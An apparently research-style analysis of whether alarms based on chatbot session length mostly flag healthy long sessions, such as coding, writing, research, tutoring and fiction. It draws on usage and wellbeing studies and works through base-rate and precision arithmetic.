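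Jellyfish classed human involvement as low when a person was active for no more than 30% of the turn. Involvement was low in 9% of the turns below the 90th percentile in length and in 83% of the longest turns. The agent was not always working either. One ran for over three hours because it was waiting for automated tests, and another did little except wake up every ten minutes to check on something. The sample covers only Jellyfish's data, and Jellyfish has an interest in the subject because it sells measurement of AI tools. Still, the pattern makes sense, and it means a timer on the agent would be least accurate for the longest runs.

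Anthropic's June study also excludes use through other companies' programming environments, where a person may well be at the keyboard, and sessions in which someone runs a single command without any conversation. It doesn't cover coding in a plain chat window either. Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2025) collected over 14,000 coding conversations for *BigCodeArena*, but on a site where people compare two models' programs side by side. Their 15 expert volunteers had to complete at least two exchanges per conversation, so the lengths partly reflect the instructions.

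#### What a detector might misread in coding

Debugging can resemble distress. Anthropic's researchers identified troubled sessions by errors, failed tests, repeated attempts at the same thing, and users expressing frustration. A detector for agitation or repetition might pick up the last two. About 26% of the Claude Code sessions in the sample were mainly about fixing something broken, although that share fell from 33% to 19% over the seven months. A keyword filter would also have trouble, because programmers routinely use words like "kill" and "orphan" when discussing processes.

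Late hours are also a weak signal of unhealthy use. Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) found that people's work with Claude at night and on weekends tends to involve tasks from better-paid occupations. The report suggests that people such as marketing managers and programmers may be more likely to work outside normal hours. The pattern held with computer and mathematical jobs excluded, so programmers alone don't explain it.

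### Writing

Writing with a chatbot takes many turns because each draft gives the user something new to change. A user might ask for a shorter opening, dislike it, restore half of the old one and then notice that the ending no longer fits. In ThoughtTrace, 57% of user messages extended or built on an earlier task, and 2.9% retried or revised it. Those conversations covered many everyday tasks, not just writing, but they suggest that people lengthen a conversation mostly by adding to what they have.

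Anthropic's economic index provides the best measurement of conversation length for writing. The median conversation that produced a blog post or article in Claude's chat and Cowork products had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, several times the median for chatbot conversations in general. Most of these conversations (81%) were for work. An ordinary writing task can therefore take about ten times as many turns as the typical WildChat conversation.

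In Claude Code, the median session that produced a blog post or article contained one human prompt. Anthropic says people made similar requests in chat and Claude Code but handed over more of the work in Claude Code. Judged by turn count, the chat user would look 13 times as absorbed as the Claude Code user, although both wanted an article. The number of turns evidently depends on the product as well as the task, and it doesn't measure how much time either person spent.

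Thirteen rounds might take 15 minutes or a whole afternoon. The index reports that women log more active minutes on chat than men after adjusting for occupation, but it gives the gap in standard deviations, which can't be converted into a typical number of minutes.

Several features of writing sessions would confuse a detector. Pasted documents inflate the amount of text. User messages in ShareChat average 135 tokens, with a standard deviation of about 1,821, so a few must be enormous and many short, and pasted drafts are a likely explanation. Revision repeats the same paragraph with small changes, so a detector that treats recurring text as fixation would flag careful editing. A writer may also leave the chat open while working on the draft in another window, and a detector that measures elapsed time could count that time as use.

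Anthropic's figure covers only blog posts, which Anthropic chose because they showed such a clear contrast between its products. Fiction and essays may follow a different pattern, and a memoirist's conversations could be much longer or shorter. None of the studies here gives a length for letters, reports or personal essays.

### Research

A quick question and a day of research look very different in a log. Of the services in the public collections, Perplexity, which combines chat with web search, is the closest to a research tool. In its ShareChat conversations, 63.3% of requests seek information, and the conversations average only 1.41 turns. Biswas and Lin found a median of one reply even among people who wrote back at least once.

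These numbers are for looking things up. Someone researching a subject may do that 40 times in a day, in separate conversations with long periods of reading in between. Each conversation would stay under a turn limit, but a session timer might count the whole day as one session. The Copilot user who saw a break reminder worked this way, but that is one person's experience, and none of the studies here measures a typical research session.

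Pasted papers and idle tabs distort the length of research sessions much as they do for writing sessions. Research also involves a lot of checking. Biswas and Lin classified how users responded to claims or recommendations that could be checked. Across all kinds of task, users asked for support or confirmation, or disputed the answer, in 28.7% of these replies. Users asked for support or confirmation 21.9% of the time when their previous message had also done so, compared with 8.2% when they had just accepted an answer.

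Among conversations with at least five relevant replies, checking and disputing made up about 71% or more of the replies in the top 10%. This group included 12.4% of the conversations that began as a search for information, 14.0% of those that began with technical help and 5.2% of those that began with writing.

A healthy research session can therefore contain long runs of doubt and disagreement. Someone verifying a citation and an anxious person seeking reassurance may both ask "Are you sure?", and the wording alone doesn't distinguish them. Subject matter can also mislead, since a mathematician who spends an evening on patterns in prime numbers will use much of the same vocabulary as the man in the delusional spiral.

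### Tutoring

Studying takes time for reasons that have little to do with the chatbot. A student may have 20 problems to solve, or an unread chapter to study before an exam. She tries a problem, asks why her answer is wrong, and tries again. Each attempt adds a turn, and a good tutor would probably lengthen the session by withholding the solution.

Measured session lengths are missing here. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) comes closest to showing exam-season peaks, but it measures shares of conversations. Coursework fell from 19% of conversations on Claude.ai in November 2025 to 12% in February 2026. Anthropic attributes part of the fall to winter breaks in some countries, and says that new sign-ups from around February also brought in more casual users. The fall is consistent with study sessions following the school calendar, but two months of data can't establish that,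 and a larger share of conversations need not mean longer ones.

Coursework is also a broader category than tutoring. In the June index, coursework conversations most often produced documents and reports (21%), followed by explanations (20%). The category includes both students who ask for a finished essay and students who work through calculus step by step, and their sessions probably have little in common.

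Students probably study with chatbots late at night before exams, though the hourly patterns Anthropic describes don't confirm this. Those patterns cover other uses, such as news at 7 a.m., recipes around 6 p.m. and sleep advice around 5 a.m. If students do study late, an alarm based on time of day would flag them when they are busiest. A detector that compares users with their own past behaviour would also flag a student who normally chats for ten minutes a day and suddenly spends four hours.

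The text would also contain false signals. A student under pressure may ask the same question five ways, call herself stupid, say that she is panicking, and want help with every step. A detector for emotional reliance could classify a week of these messages as growing dependence on the chatbot. That might be correct in some cases, but the same messages are normal from someone who is struggling with organic chemistry and will stop using the chatbot after the exam.

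### Fiction

Interactive fiction has no natural stopping point comparable to a programmer fixing a bug, because the conversation is itself the entertainment and each reply can lead to another scene. This should lead to very long conversations, and the logs do contain some.

*PIPPA* (2023) is a collection of role-play conversations from Character.AI, a service where people chat with invented characters. The median conversation has 10 turns, the mean is 40.41 (standard deviation 145), and the longest has 11,491. Each message probably counts as one turn, so the median would be about five exchanges and the longest conversation more than 5,700.

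Even here, half the conversations are fairly short, perhaps because people try a character, lose interest and move on to another. But the mean is four times the median, so a small number of conversations account for much of the text. These figures are lengths of whole threads, so they don't show whether the person with 11,491 turns wrote them in a few intense weeks or over a year of short visits. The logs are also at least three years old and come from one service.

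In *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being*, a study of Character.AI users in *Nature Human Behaviour*, participants reported how long they had chatted per day over the past week. The average answer was 2.75 on a six-point scale, where 2 means 10 to 30 minutes, 3 means 31 to 60 minutes and 6 means more than three hours. An average of categories can't be converted into minutes, and people often misjudge their own use. The figure also covers everything participants did on the service, including companionship, so it measures daily use rather than the length of a storytelling session.

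The study also shows what a detector would find in users' chats. Participants donated their chat histories, and a model sorted the conversations into themes. In one collaborative story, the user and the chatbot played a prince and a goblin girl who had swapped bodies and were talking through their feelings and new responsibilities. In other stories, characters flirted, threatened each other or reanimated corpses. Another group of conversations explored mortality and the nature of the universe, one of them through a surreal journey across several realities.

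Most warning signs can appear in long fiction sessions without anything being wrong. A character may declare love for the user because the plot is a romance. If a novelist is writing about a robot that believes it is conscious, the chatbot will argue at length, in character, that it has an inner life. Someone who read only those replies might conclude that the chatbot was feeding a delusion. Violence and despair are also common in fiction, and a 300-turn tragedy will contain plenty of both.

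Even the researchers who sorted these conversations had trouble telling fiction from fact. The study lists under "Emotional and Social Support" a user who wants a wise being's help to overcome timidity, carry on a legacy and play a part in an ongoing conflict. Judging from the summary, this could easily be a scene from a fantasy story. The study also lists under "Risky and Dark Roleplay" a conversation about making and selling methamphetamine in which the user shares personal experience, which could be fiction or fact.

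The donated chats also included disclosures of suicidal thoughts, self-hatred and abuse, so they can't serve as a sample of healthy role-play. They also don't represent all the participants. Only 237 people donated, and after adjustment for other traits, donors tended to report lower well-being and to disclose more to their chatbots.

People write fiction with general assistants as well as on Character.AI. Over 80% of the creative-writing conversations in Anthropic's June index were personal, most commonly fan fiction, worldbuilding and poetry. Using a general assistant doesn't indicate that the text is a story, as using a character app would. The index doesn't report how long these conversations last.

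### The evidence on length, by task

| Task | Typical length | Source | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| All conversations | Median of 1 turn in WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, 2 in ShareChat | Yan and colleagues | Large samples, but users consented to logging or chose to share; no session lengths |
| Coding with an agent | About 4 turns per session; median of 45 seconds of agent work per turn | Anthropic | Good for the agent's time, from company data; the user's own time is unknown |
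| Writing | Median of 13 rounds for a blog post or article in chat and Cowork, 1 prompt in Claude Code | Anthropic | Fair for this one kind of writing; no durations |
| Research | Not found; conversations on Perplexity average 1.41 turns | Yan and colleagues | Weak, because most of these are probably quick lookups |
| Tutoring | Not found | Anthropic gives only coursework's share of conversations | No evidence on length |
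| Fiction | Median of 10 messages per conversation, mean of 40 | *PIPPA* | Fair for role-play on one service in 2023 or earlier; says nothing about hours |

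## Whether long productive use is harmless

Flagging the programmer with the five-hour bug has counted as a false alarm so far because the session did her no harm. Suppose instead that she fixed the bug at 3 a.m., slept through a morning meeting and can't explain the fix to her team. She still got what she wanted, but the alarm was false only if lost sleep and poor understanding don't count as harms.

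That decision can greatly change the number of false alarms. In an invented example, an alarm flags 100 long sessions, of which 2 involved a delusional spiral and another 18 left the user short a night's sleep. If only the delusional spirals count as harm, 98 flags are false and precision is 2%. If lost sleep counts too, 80 flags are false and precision is 20%, even though the detector and users are the same. Studies of real users give some idea of the harm ordinary use can do.

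### Time spent and wellbeing

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, ran a four-week trial at the MIT Media Lab with OpenAI. They asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned each person to text or one of two voices, and to personal topics, non-personal topics or any topic they chose, but did not assign how long people chatted.

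People who chatted for longer each day ended the month lonelier (regression coefficient 0.03) and socialised less (−0.05). They also scored higher on emotional dependence (0.10) and on problematic use (0.04), meaning excessive and compulsive use with bad consequences. These are correlations. The researchers adjusted for people's scores at the start, so the results don't just reflect lonely people chatting more. But someone whose relationship ended in the second week might chat more and also finish the month lonelier. The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot.

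Use in the trial was light, averaging 5.3 minutes a day. The heaviest user averaged 27.7 minutes a day, or about 13 hours over the month. Applying the results to five-hour sessions, or to the 20 hours a week that Anthropic reports for Claude Code, would be a guess.

Surprisingly, dependence rose more steeply with time among people assigned non-personal topics than among those who chose their own (0.05). Fang and colleagues suggest that some people may come to rely on a chatbot for decisions and problem-solving without much emotional sharing. The evidence for this is weak because people chose how long to chat, and the assigned topics, such as how historical events shaped modern technology, were not their own work. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that long use is safe just because the topic is practical.

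The companion study, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), compared a random sample of ChatGPT voice users with power users, who had ranked among the top 1,000 voice users on at least one day. Very heavy use was associated with more signs of dependence, but the two groups differed only slightly in 4,076 survey replies, and only a minority of each considered ChatGPT a friend. A programmer who only typed to the chatbot would not have counted as a power user.

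Part of any link between long conversations and signs of distress may come from how researchers measure distress. Phang and colleagues analysed the trial's conversations with software that checked individual messages for emotional cues and marked the whole conversation if it detected a cue in any message. If such a tool wrongly flagged one message in 100, with errors independent of each other, it would mark about 10% of healthy 10-message conversations and 87% of healthy 200-message ones. The researchers acknowledge this bias and adjusted for it in a separate analysis.

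### Two weeks without AI assistants

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 US ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for different lengths of time. Of these users, 84.4% said they used ChatGPT most often for productivity. The researchers paid 306 participants to abstain for 14 days. The other 319 abstained for one day, so that participants would be less likely to guess what the researchers hoped to find. A browser extension blocked the main AI services.

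| Outcome | Effect of the longer break, in standard deviations | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness during the study | −0.10 | 0.028 |
| Loneliness two weeks afterwards | −0.16 | 0.016 |
| Frequency of in-person contact | +0.18 | 0.019 |
| Social support | +0.10 | 0.015 |
| Daily time spent working | −0.05 | 0.576 |

A tenth of a standard deviation is a small effect, enough to move someone from the middle of the loneliness ranking to about the 46th percentile. The break had no significant effect on mood or wider wellbeing. People in the longer break mentioned an improvement in 41.5% of their answers about their social lives, and little or no change in 42.3%. Some people had asked relatives for recipes or brainstormed with colleagues when they would normally have asked a chatbot.

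The result needs replication. The researchers chose a sample size that could detect an effect of 0.3, three times what they found. Participants knew how long their break was and reported their own loneliness. About 26% of the one-day group dropped out before the final survey, compared with 14% of the two-week group, although adjusting for this gave similar estimates. The Jerusalem Post's *Taking a two-week break from ChatGPT reduces loneliness in users, study shows* adds that the paper had not yet been peer reviewed, and that OpenAI helped pay participants but had no role in the design or analysis. The study also excluded people who wouldn't give up AI for $40 a week, and they may be the most attached to it.

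Most important for a prolonged-use detector, the effect on loneliness did not vary with how much time people spent on AI each day (an interaction of 0.002, p = 0.965), but it was larger for people who had held a ChatGPT account for longer. If ordinary use does leave people with less company, someone who gets 20 minutes of help a day may lose about as much of it as someone who works with a chatbot all afternoon. An alarm based on length would then be nearly useless for finding this harm. The experiment also doesn't show that a five-minute pause helps, since it tested two weeks without any assistant.

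### When people say they can't stop

Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, analysed 334 Reddit entries in which people described their own addictive use. They classed 125 as escapist role-play and 86 as attachment to a companion. Another 13 described what they call an epistemic rabbit hole, in which someone compulsively asks questions, neglecting their wellbeing and responsibilities.

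These 13 cases matter most here because the users told themselves they were being productive. Nine of the 13 mentioned symptoms, and six of those nine described conflict with the rest of their lives. One person reported headaches, brain fog and a ruined attention span. A detector that relied on the stated purpose would have classified these sessions as research and not flagged them.

Creative use can have a similar problem. One long-time writer of fan fiction spent whole nights with chatbots before work and eventually stopped writing. Another felt their prose had got worse. The novelist with the month-long thread could be doing well or could be in the same position, and her message count would not show which.

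The Reddit posts can't show how common these problems are, because the researchers searched for posts about addiction. The posts are also self-reports. Shen and colleagues cite Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux (2025), who question the idea of chatbot addiction because they see too little evidence of impaired functioning. Some Reddit users do describe lost sleep and neglected work, which partly answers that objection, but their accounts aren't enough for a diagnosis.

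Drexel University's *Teens Are Becoming Concerned About Their Attachment to AI Chatbots* describes a similar study of 318 posts about Character.AI by self-identified teenagers. The researchers found all six usual components of behavioural addiction, including a need for increasing use. Shen and colleagues found no clear pattern of rising hours. The users they studied more often opened additional threads or brought the chatbot new kinds of task, which a session timer could easily miss.

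Purpose seems to matter on average. Shen and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Xing Zhang and colleagues, *Investigating AI Chatbot Dependence*, which found that the link between dependence and wellbeing varied with what people used chatbots for. People who mainly looked for information reported greater wellbeing. This is a correlation, and a small number of information seekers could still be in trouble.

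### Coding through the night

Programmers give the most vivid accounts of unhealthy productive use. In Axios' *AI agents are scrambling power users' brains* (2026), OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy says he spends 16 hours a day directing coding agents and feels "extremely nervous" when he has unused tokens near the end of the month. Quentin Rousseau, a software company co-founder, couldn't sleep for months after switching to agents and eventually needed medication. He compares the tools to slot machines because a prompt sometimes works and sometimes fails badly.

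The developer Armin Ronacher gives an example of work that only seemed productive. In a passage quoted in Digital Humanities Now's *Breaking the Spell of Vibe Coding* (2026), he says he spent two months prompting Claude excessively and losing sleep. He felt great about many of the tools he built, but then found he hardly used them or they didn't work as he had thought.

These are a few well-known enthusiasts, and group data show a much milder pattern. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) found that 37.2% of commits (saved changes to code) containing AI-involved code fell outside working hours, compared with 35.8% of other commits. It found no consistent difference at weekends.

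Multitudes, a company that sells software for tracking engineering work, reported a larger change. According to Scientific American's *AI was supposed to save coders time*, the company studied more than 500 developers and found 19.6% more commits outside normal hours and 27.2% more merged pull requests, the packages of code accepted into a project. Late work may therefore have grown no faster than total output. The report doesn't prove that AI caused either change, and the company's founder thinks pressure from employers contributed to the longer hours.

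Higher output doesn't always require many more days at work. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a company that set out to double its merged pull requests per engineer. The company reached that goal after ten months, and extra working days explained at most a fifth of the increase. That figure doesn't account for the length of each day, so the developers may also have worked longer days.

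Long hours can also build up across short sessions. Scientific American describes research at the University of California, Berkeley, on a US technology company where employees worked more hours after adopting AI. They began prompting it during lunch, breaks and meetings, and some found their time off less refreshing. An alarm for three-hour sessions might never go off for someone who uses a chatbot for five minutes in every break.

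The programmer's trouble explaining her fix also has some experimental support. Scientific American reports an Anthropic experiment in which engineers completed a task with an unfamiliar software library. Those who had AI help were not significantly faster, and they scored 17% lower on a quiz afterwards, with the biggest gap on debugging. People who asked the AI questions generally did better than those who only had it write code.

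*(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) also found that coding agents harmed comprehension. Among its 27 agent users, those who copied the task's criteria into their prompts understood the code least, and those who expressed the criteria in code syntax understood it best. The sample is small, and people chose their own way of prompting. But both studies suggest that what someone learns depends on how they use the tool, so a short session could harm understanding as much as a long one.

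### The case against treating long hours as harm

Heavy use may be a result of trouble rather than its cause. A lonely person may chat more because nobody else is around, and a programmer may work late because her employer has set a deadline. In either case, a shorter session could leave the original problem unsolved. Deadlines don't explain all the evidence, since the repository study found that AI-involved commits were less frequent in the 30 days before a release, but they may still explain some people's heavy use.

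Hours are also a poor measure of disorder. Shen and colleagues summarise the World Health Organization's ICD-11 criteria for gaming disorder: impaired control, growing priority over other interests and daily activities, and continuation despite negative consequences, typically over 12 months. The criteria do not include a number of hours played. Fang and colleagues cite gaming research in which intensely involved players did better than lonely players who played more casually.

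Survey questions can blur this distinction. Coddy's *ai coding addiction report*, a vendor's survey, puts 41% of developers in a "Hooked" group because they reported at least three of four signs of compulsive use. The signs include losing track of time and promising oneself just one more iteration. Many people absorbed in work they enjoy would report both.

Adults can also reasonably decide that a long night's work is worth it, even if it is tiring. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of 203 developers, 72% of those who answered said agents made coding more enjoyable. Half of all respondents both said agents reduced their workload and found at least five kinds of supervision very or extremely demanding.

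Some cases are hard to judge. A developer named Sims told LeadDev, a trade publication, that he had always stayed up late when he felt he was onto something new. Coding agents now lead him to work through nights and weekends, and he finds it difficult to step away once something works. That could be enthusiasm or the start of a problem. It would help to know whether he can stop when he decides to, and how this work affects the rest of his week.

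### Tests of a healthy long session

Four tests follow from these cases. They draw on the gaming criteria but add the user's own later judgement.

| Test | What a healthy user could say | What a chat log can show |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose met | "I got what I came for, and it was useful" | Partly: whether the code ran or the draft was finished, but rarely whether anyone used it |
| Able to stop | "I could stop when I meant to" | Partly: a user who writes "last question tonight" and continues for two hours |
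| Sleep and obligations kept | "I slept enough and did what I had promised to do" | Hours of use, if the company records local time; missed sleep or work only if the user mentions it |
| No regret afterwards | "I would spend the time that way again" | Almost nothing, unless the user returns and says so |

Logged activity at 3 a.m. is weak evidence that a user is losing sleep, because it could come from a nurse on a night shift or from an agent running while its owner sleeps. A single late night also means much less than the same pattern every night for a month, so a company would have to look across sessions.

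Asking the user fills some of these gaps, but the answer depends on when the user is asked. During his two months of prompting, Ronacher might well have said that he was getting what he wanted. The man with the prime numbers would probably say the same, and would regret nothing while he still believed in his discovery. Asking him about sleep or missed work would be more useful, because he could answer truthfully while still believing in it.

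An honest user could pass all four tests and still be worse off. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe instead of phoning a relative gets what she wanted, can stop at once, sleeps well and has nothing to regret. If Zhao and colleagues are right, many such exchanges may leave her slightly lonelier, though the effect would not be visible in any single session.

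## Base rates: how many flagged sessions are likely to be healthy

When harm is rare, most people flagged for long sessions will be healthy, even if harmed users are far more likely than others to have long sessions. Based on the best public estimates of how rare serious trouble is, an alarm triggered by session length would probably be wrong about more than nine in ten of the people it flags. Those estimates are shaky, though, and with a broad enough definition of harm, most of the flagged people can count as harmed.

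### How rare the harm is

The most useful figures come from OpenAI, which in October 2025 estimated how many ChatGPT users show signs of three kinds of trouble.

| Possible sign | Share of users active in a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% (explicit signs only) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit signs, including suicidal thoughts) |

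Some users show more than one kind of sign, so adding the user rates would count them more than once. The share with at least one sign is between 0.15%, if the groups overlap completely, and 0.37%, if they don't overlap at all.

Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* converted the percentages into numbers of people. Of 800 million weekly users, 560,000 showed signs of psychosis or mania in a given week and 1.2 million showed heightened attachment. The newsletter hoped for updated figures within a year, but none seem to have appeared. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) raised the user count to more than 900 million and gave no new rates. By October 2026 the count was 1.2 billion, according to OpenAI's *Helping teens learn, plan, and shape the future of AI*. This growth increases the number of people in trouble but doesn't change an alarm's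 precision, which depends on the rate.

The rates themselves come from a detector, and OpenAI says in a footnote that it has to "tolerate some false positives" to get useful recall. It compares this to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, which happens to be the same rate as the 0.01% of messages with signs of psychosis or mania. A test for such a disease that caught every sick person and wrongly flagged only one healthy person in 1,000 would still flag about ten healthy people for each sick one.

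The same kind of error could distort the prevalence figures. If OpenAI's system wrongly flagged 0.1% of healthy users, those mistakes would account for about two thirds of a measured rate of 0.15%. The true rate would then be 0.05% if the system caught every real case, or about 0.2% if it caught only a quarter of them. OpenAI doesn't publish the system's error rates or say whether it corrected for them. It warns that small differences in measurement can significantly affect the numbers, and that its estimates may change materially.

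Definitions can change the figures even more. McBain, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations*, used a language model to classify 620,699 ChatGPT conversations from WildChat. They found that an identifiable real person explicitly sought help for a psychological problem in 0.21% of conversations, while mental health came up, even peripherally, in 4.90%, or 23 times as many. The wider definition doesn't require a real person, so it could presumably include a student's essay on depression or a scene in a novel.

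The higher figure, 4.90%, also illustrates how a classifier's false flags can outnumber its correct ones. McBain and colleagues checked their classifier against human reviewers on 370 conversations and found a specificity of 95%, so it wrongly flagged 5% of the conversations that weren't about mental health. If that error rate held across the whole collection, false flags alone would produce a rate of about 5%. It probably didn't hold. The published accuracy figures imply that about 10% of the validation sample concerned mental health, so the reviewers may have applied a different standard from the one behind the 4.90%. Still, we can't determine from this check how many of the flagged conversations were really about mental health.

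None of these studies measures harm from prolonged use. OpenAI counts people who show signs of trouble, regardless of whether ChatGPT contributed to it or how long they chat. McBain and colleagues count conversations on a topic, and someone who asks for help with anxiety may benefit from asking. So 0.15% is only a proxy for the base rate relevant to a prolonged-use detector.

### An example with a million users

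Now take an alarm based on session length, on a service with 1,000,000 weekly users. The example needs three numbers, and all three are assumptions:

- 0.15% of users come to harm, borrowing OpenAI's rate for emotional attachment. That makes 1,500 harmed users and 998,500 healthy ones.
- The alarm goes off for 60% of the harmed users.
- The alarm goes off for 5% of the healthy users.

The alarm then flags 900 harmed users and 49,925 healthy ones. Its precision is 900 out of 50,825, or 1.8%, so it flags about 55 healthy people for each harmed one. It also misses 600 harmed users.

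Bayes' rule gives the same answer. The odds of harm before the flag are 1,500 to 998,500, or about 1 to 666. The likelihood ratio is 60% divided by 5%, or 12, so the odds after the flag are about 1 to 55. For half the flagged users to be harmed, the likelihood ratio would have to be about 666. An alarm that still caught 60% of harmed users could then flag only about one in 1,100 healthy users, instead of one in 20.

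Even so, a flagged user is about 28 times as likely to have come to harm as an unflagged one (1.8% compared with 0.06%). That may justify a gentle reminder, depending on the downsides of sending 49,925 needless ones, but it would not justify telling a user that something is wrong with them.

The example counts each person once a week. Precision per session could be higher if harmed users have long sessions nearly every day, or lower if most of their long sessions are ordinary work.

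No public data support the 60%, and only one published figure is relevant to the 5%. The Indian Express's *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* reports that less than 2% of teenage users chat for more than three hours straight. The article doesn't give the period this figure covers, and adults may behave differently. But if 5% is too high for an alarm set at three hours, the example makes that alarm look worse than it is.

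Whatever the recall, precision can't exceed the base rate divided by the share of users flagged. Suppose the alarm flags 2% of a million users, or 20,000 people. Even if all 1,500 harmed users were among them, precision would be only 7.5%. With a base rate of 0.15%, if an alarm flags more than 0.3% of users, most of its flags must be false alarms, regardless of the signal it uses.

### Changing the assumptions

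The table below varies the inputs. All the numbers are invented except the base rates in the first three rows, which come from OpenAI's estimates.

| Case | Base rate | Harmed users flagged | Healthy users flagged | Likelihood ratio | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | 0.15% | 60% | 5% | 12 | 1.8% |
| Only psychosis or mania counts | 0.07% | 60% | 5% | 12 | 0.8% |
| Stricter threshold | 0.15% | 30% | 0.5% | 60 | 8% |
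| Companion app | 5% | 60% | 5% | 12 | 39% |
| Companion app where healthy users also stay long | 5% | 60% | 20% | 3 | 14% |
| Lost sleep counts as harm | 10% | 60% | 5% | 12 | 57% |
| Lost sleep counts, but length is a weaker sign of it | 10% | 30% | 5% | 6 | 40% |

#### A stricter threshold

If harm becomes more common as sessions get longer, raising the threshold, for example from three hours to eight, should remove a larger share of healthy users than of harmed ones. In the table, this raises precision from 1.8% to 8%, but the number of harmed users missed rises from 600 to 1,050 out of 1,500. A higher threshold might also fail to improve precision, because some of the longest recorded sessions may come from coding agents running unattended, and these would make up a larger share of the flags.

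A mental health app's text-reading detector shows the trade-off in practice. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) audited conversations on Ash, a chatbot made by Slingshot AI, where several of them work. A language model read each conversation four times, looking for suicidal thoughts or self-harm. In September 2025, one positive reading was enough to flag a conversation. Clinicians reviewed the 276 flagged conversations that the app's own safety classifier had missed and confirmed 45 (16%). In December, flagging a conversation took three positive readings out of four, and clinicians confirmed 35 of 68 (51%). Precision was much higher under the stricter rule, and clinicians confirmed somewhat fewer cases, although the two batches came from different months.

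#### A higher base rate

With a likelihood ratio of 12, half the flagged users are harmed once the base rate reaches 1 in 13, or about 7.7%. A companion app might come closer to that rate than a general assistant, because it attracts people who want company. No good published rate exists for companion apps, so the 5% in the table is a guess. Their healthy users probably also chat for longer, which makes length a weaker signal. If the alarm flags 20% of those healthy users, precision falls from 39% to 14%.

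Ash can stand in for a service with a higher base rate, though it is a therapy product and its detector looks for suicidal or self-harm content. Clinicians who hadn't seen the detector's results read 600 randomly chosen conversations and found such content in six, or 1.0%. The detector flagged all six and five others, for a precision of 54.5% and a likelihood ratio of about 119. Stamatis and colleagues say they favoured recall because clinicians check the flags afterwards. With only six real cases, these figures are rough. At a base rate of 0.15%, the same detector's precision would drop to about 15%.

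Likelihood ratios can also change from one set of conversations to another. *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (2025) tested a filter for mental health crises on two sets of messages. On the first, it caught 99% of the crises and wrongly flagged 0.8% of the other messages, a likelihood ratio of about 124. On the second, it caught 98.2% and wrongly flagged 14.1%, a ratio of about 7. At a base rate of 0.15%, 16% of flags would be correct with the first ratio and 1% with the second. Both ratios are well below the 666 needed for half of flags to be correct, and a flag based only on time, without regard to what people wrote, seems unlikely to do better than the filter.

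A company could also try to raise the base rate by applying the alarm only to people at high risk, but this may not work well for psychosis. Dolan (2026), in *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real*, reports on a study at one large medical centre where 61% of the cases involved patients in their first episode of psychosis. An alarm restricted to people with a known history of psychosis would therefore miss many of the people it was meant for, even if the company had their medical records.

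#### A broader definition of harm

The conclusion fails most easily if harm includes lost sleep, such as the programmer's lost night. The base rate might then be 10% instead of 0.15%, and an alarm with the same likelihood ratio would be right more often than wrong. Session length is a plausible sign of lost sleep, since long sessions can take up time people would otherwise spend sleeping. Nobody has measured how often ChatGPT users lose sleep to it, so the 10% is hypothetical.

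A broader definition can also make session length a weaker signal. If ordinary use makes people slightly lonelier regardless of how many hours they spend, as the trial by Zhao and colleagues suggests, long sessions are no more common among those affected and the likelihood ratio is 1. The alarm's precision then equals the base rate, so flagging people at random would do just as well, even if the precision looks respectable at, say, 30%.

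Detecting depression from the text of chats runs into the same difficulty. *Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (2026) compared people who scored at least 10 on a depression questionnaire with people who scored lower. Mental health accounted for 5.7% of conversations in the higher-scoring group and 3.1% in the other, a ratio of only about 1.8. Many more people have symptoms of depression than have delusions about prime numbers, but the chats of people with depression symptoms seem to differ less from everyone else's.

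The claim that most flagged users are healthy is fairly safe when the flag is meant to detect psychosis, mania or severe attachment on a general assistant. For companion apps, nobody has published the numbers needed to judge it. The claim may well be false if the flag is also meant to detect tiredness and neglected chores.

### Whether healthy long sessions are the main source

If an alarm flags sessions by length alone, its false alarms are all benign long sessions by definition. The claim that such sessions are the main source of false alarms is therefore true whether the alarm's precision is 2% or 98%, and it gives no reason to think the alarm is bad.

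The one exception is when the recorded session length is wrong. The Copilot user with a tab open all afternoon may have spent less than an hour on the chatbot, and a coding agent can keep running while its user is at lunch. Alarms in such cases are false because no person used the chatbot for a long time. A company could prevent some of them by measuring activity better, without learning anything about the user's health.

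Which task produces the most false alarms depends on the product. A task's contribution is its share of all sessions multiplied by the fraction of its sessions that are long and healthy, so a small category can contribute as much as a large one if a larger fraction of its sessions are long and healthy. Suppose writing makes up 28% of sessions and 1% of writing sessions are long, while role-play makes up 2% of sessions and 15% of those are long. If all the long sessions are healthy, 10,000 sessions produce 28 false alarms from writing and 30 from role-play.

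Companies have published the first of these two numbers but rarely the second. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* cites an analysis of about a million ChatGPT conversations from May 2024 to July 2025. Practical guidance accounted for 28.3% of them, writing for 28.1%, information for 21.3%, and relationships and personal reflection for 1.9%. On Claude.ai, roughly 6% of conversations in spring 2026 sought personal guidance. These are shares of all conversations, most of them short, and long sessions could have a very different mix. Nearly all the false alarms would come from programmers on a coding tool and from fiction and companionship on a role-play app.

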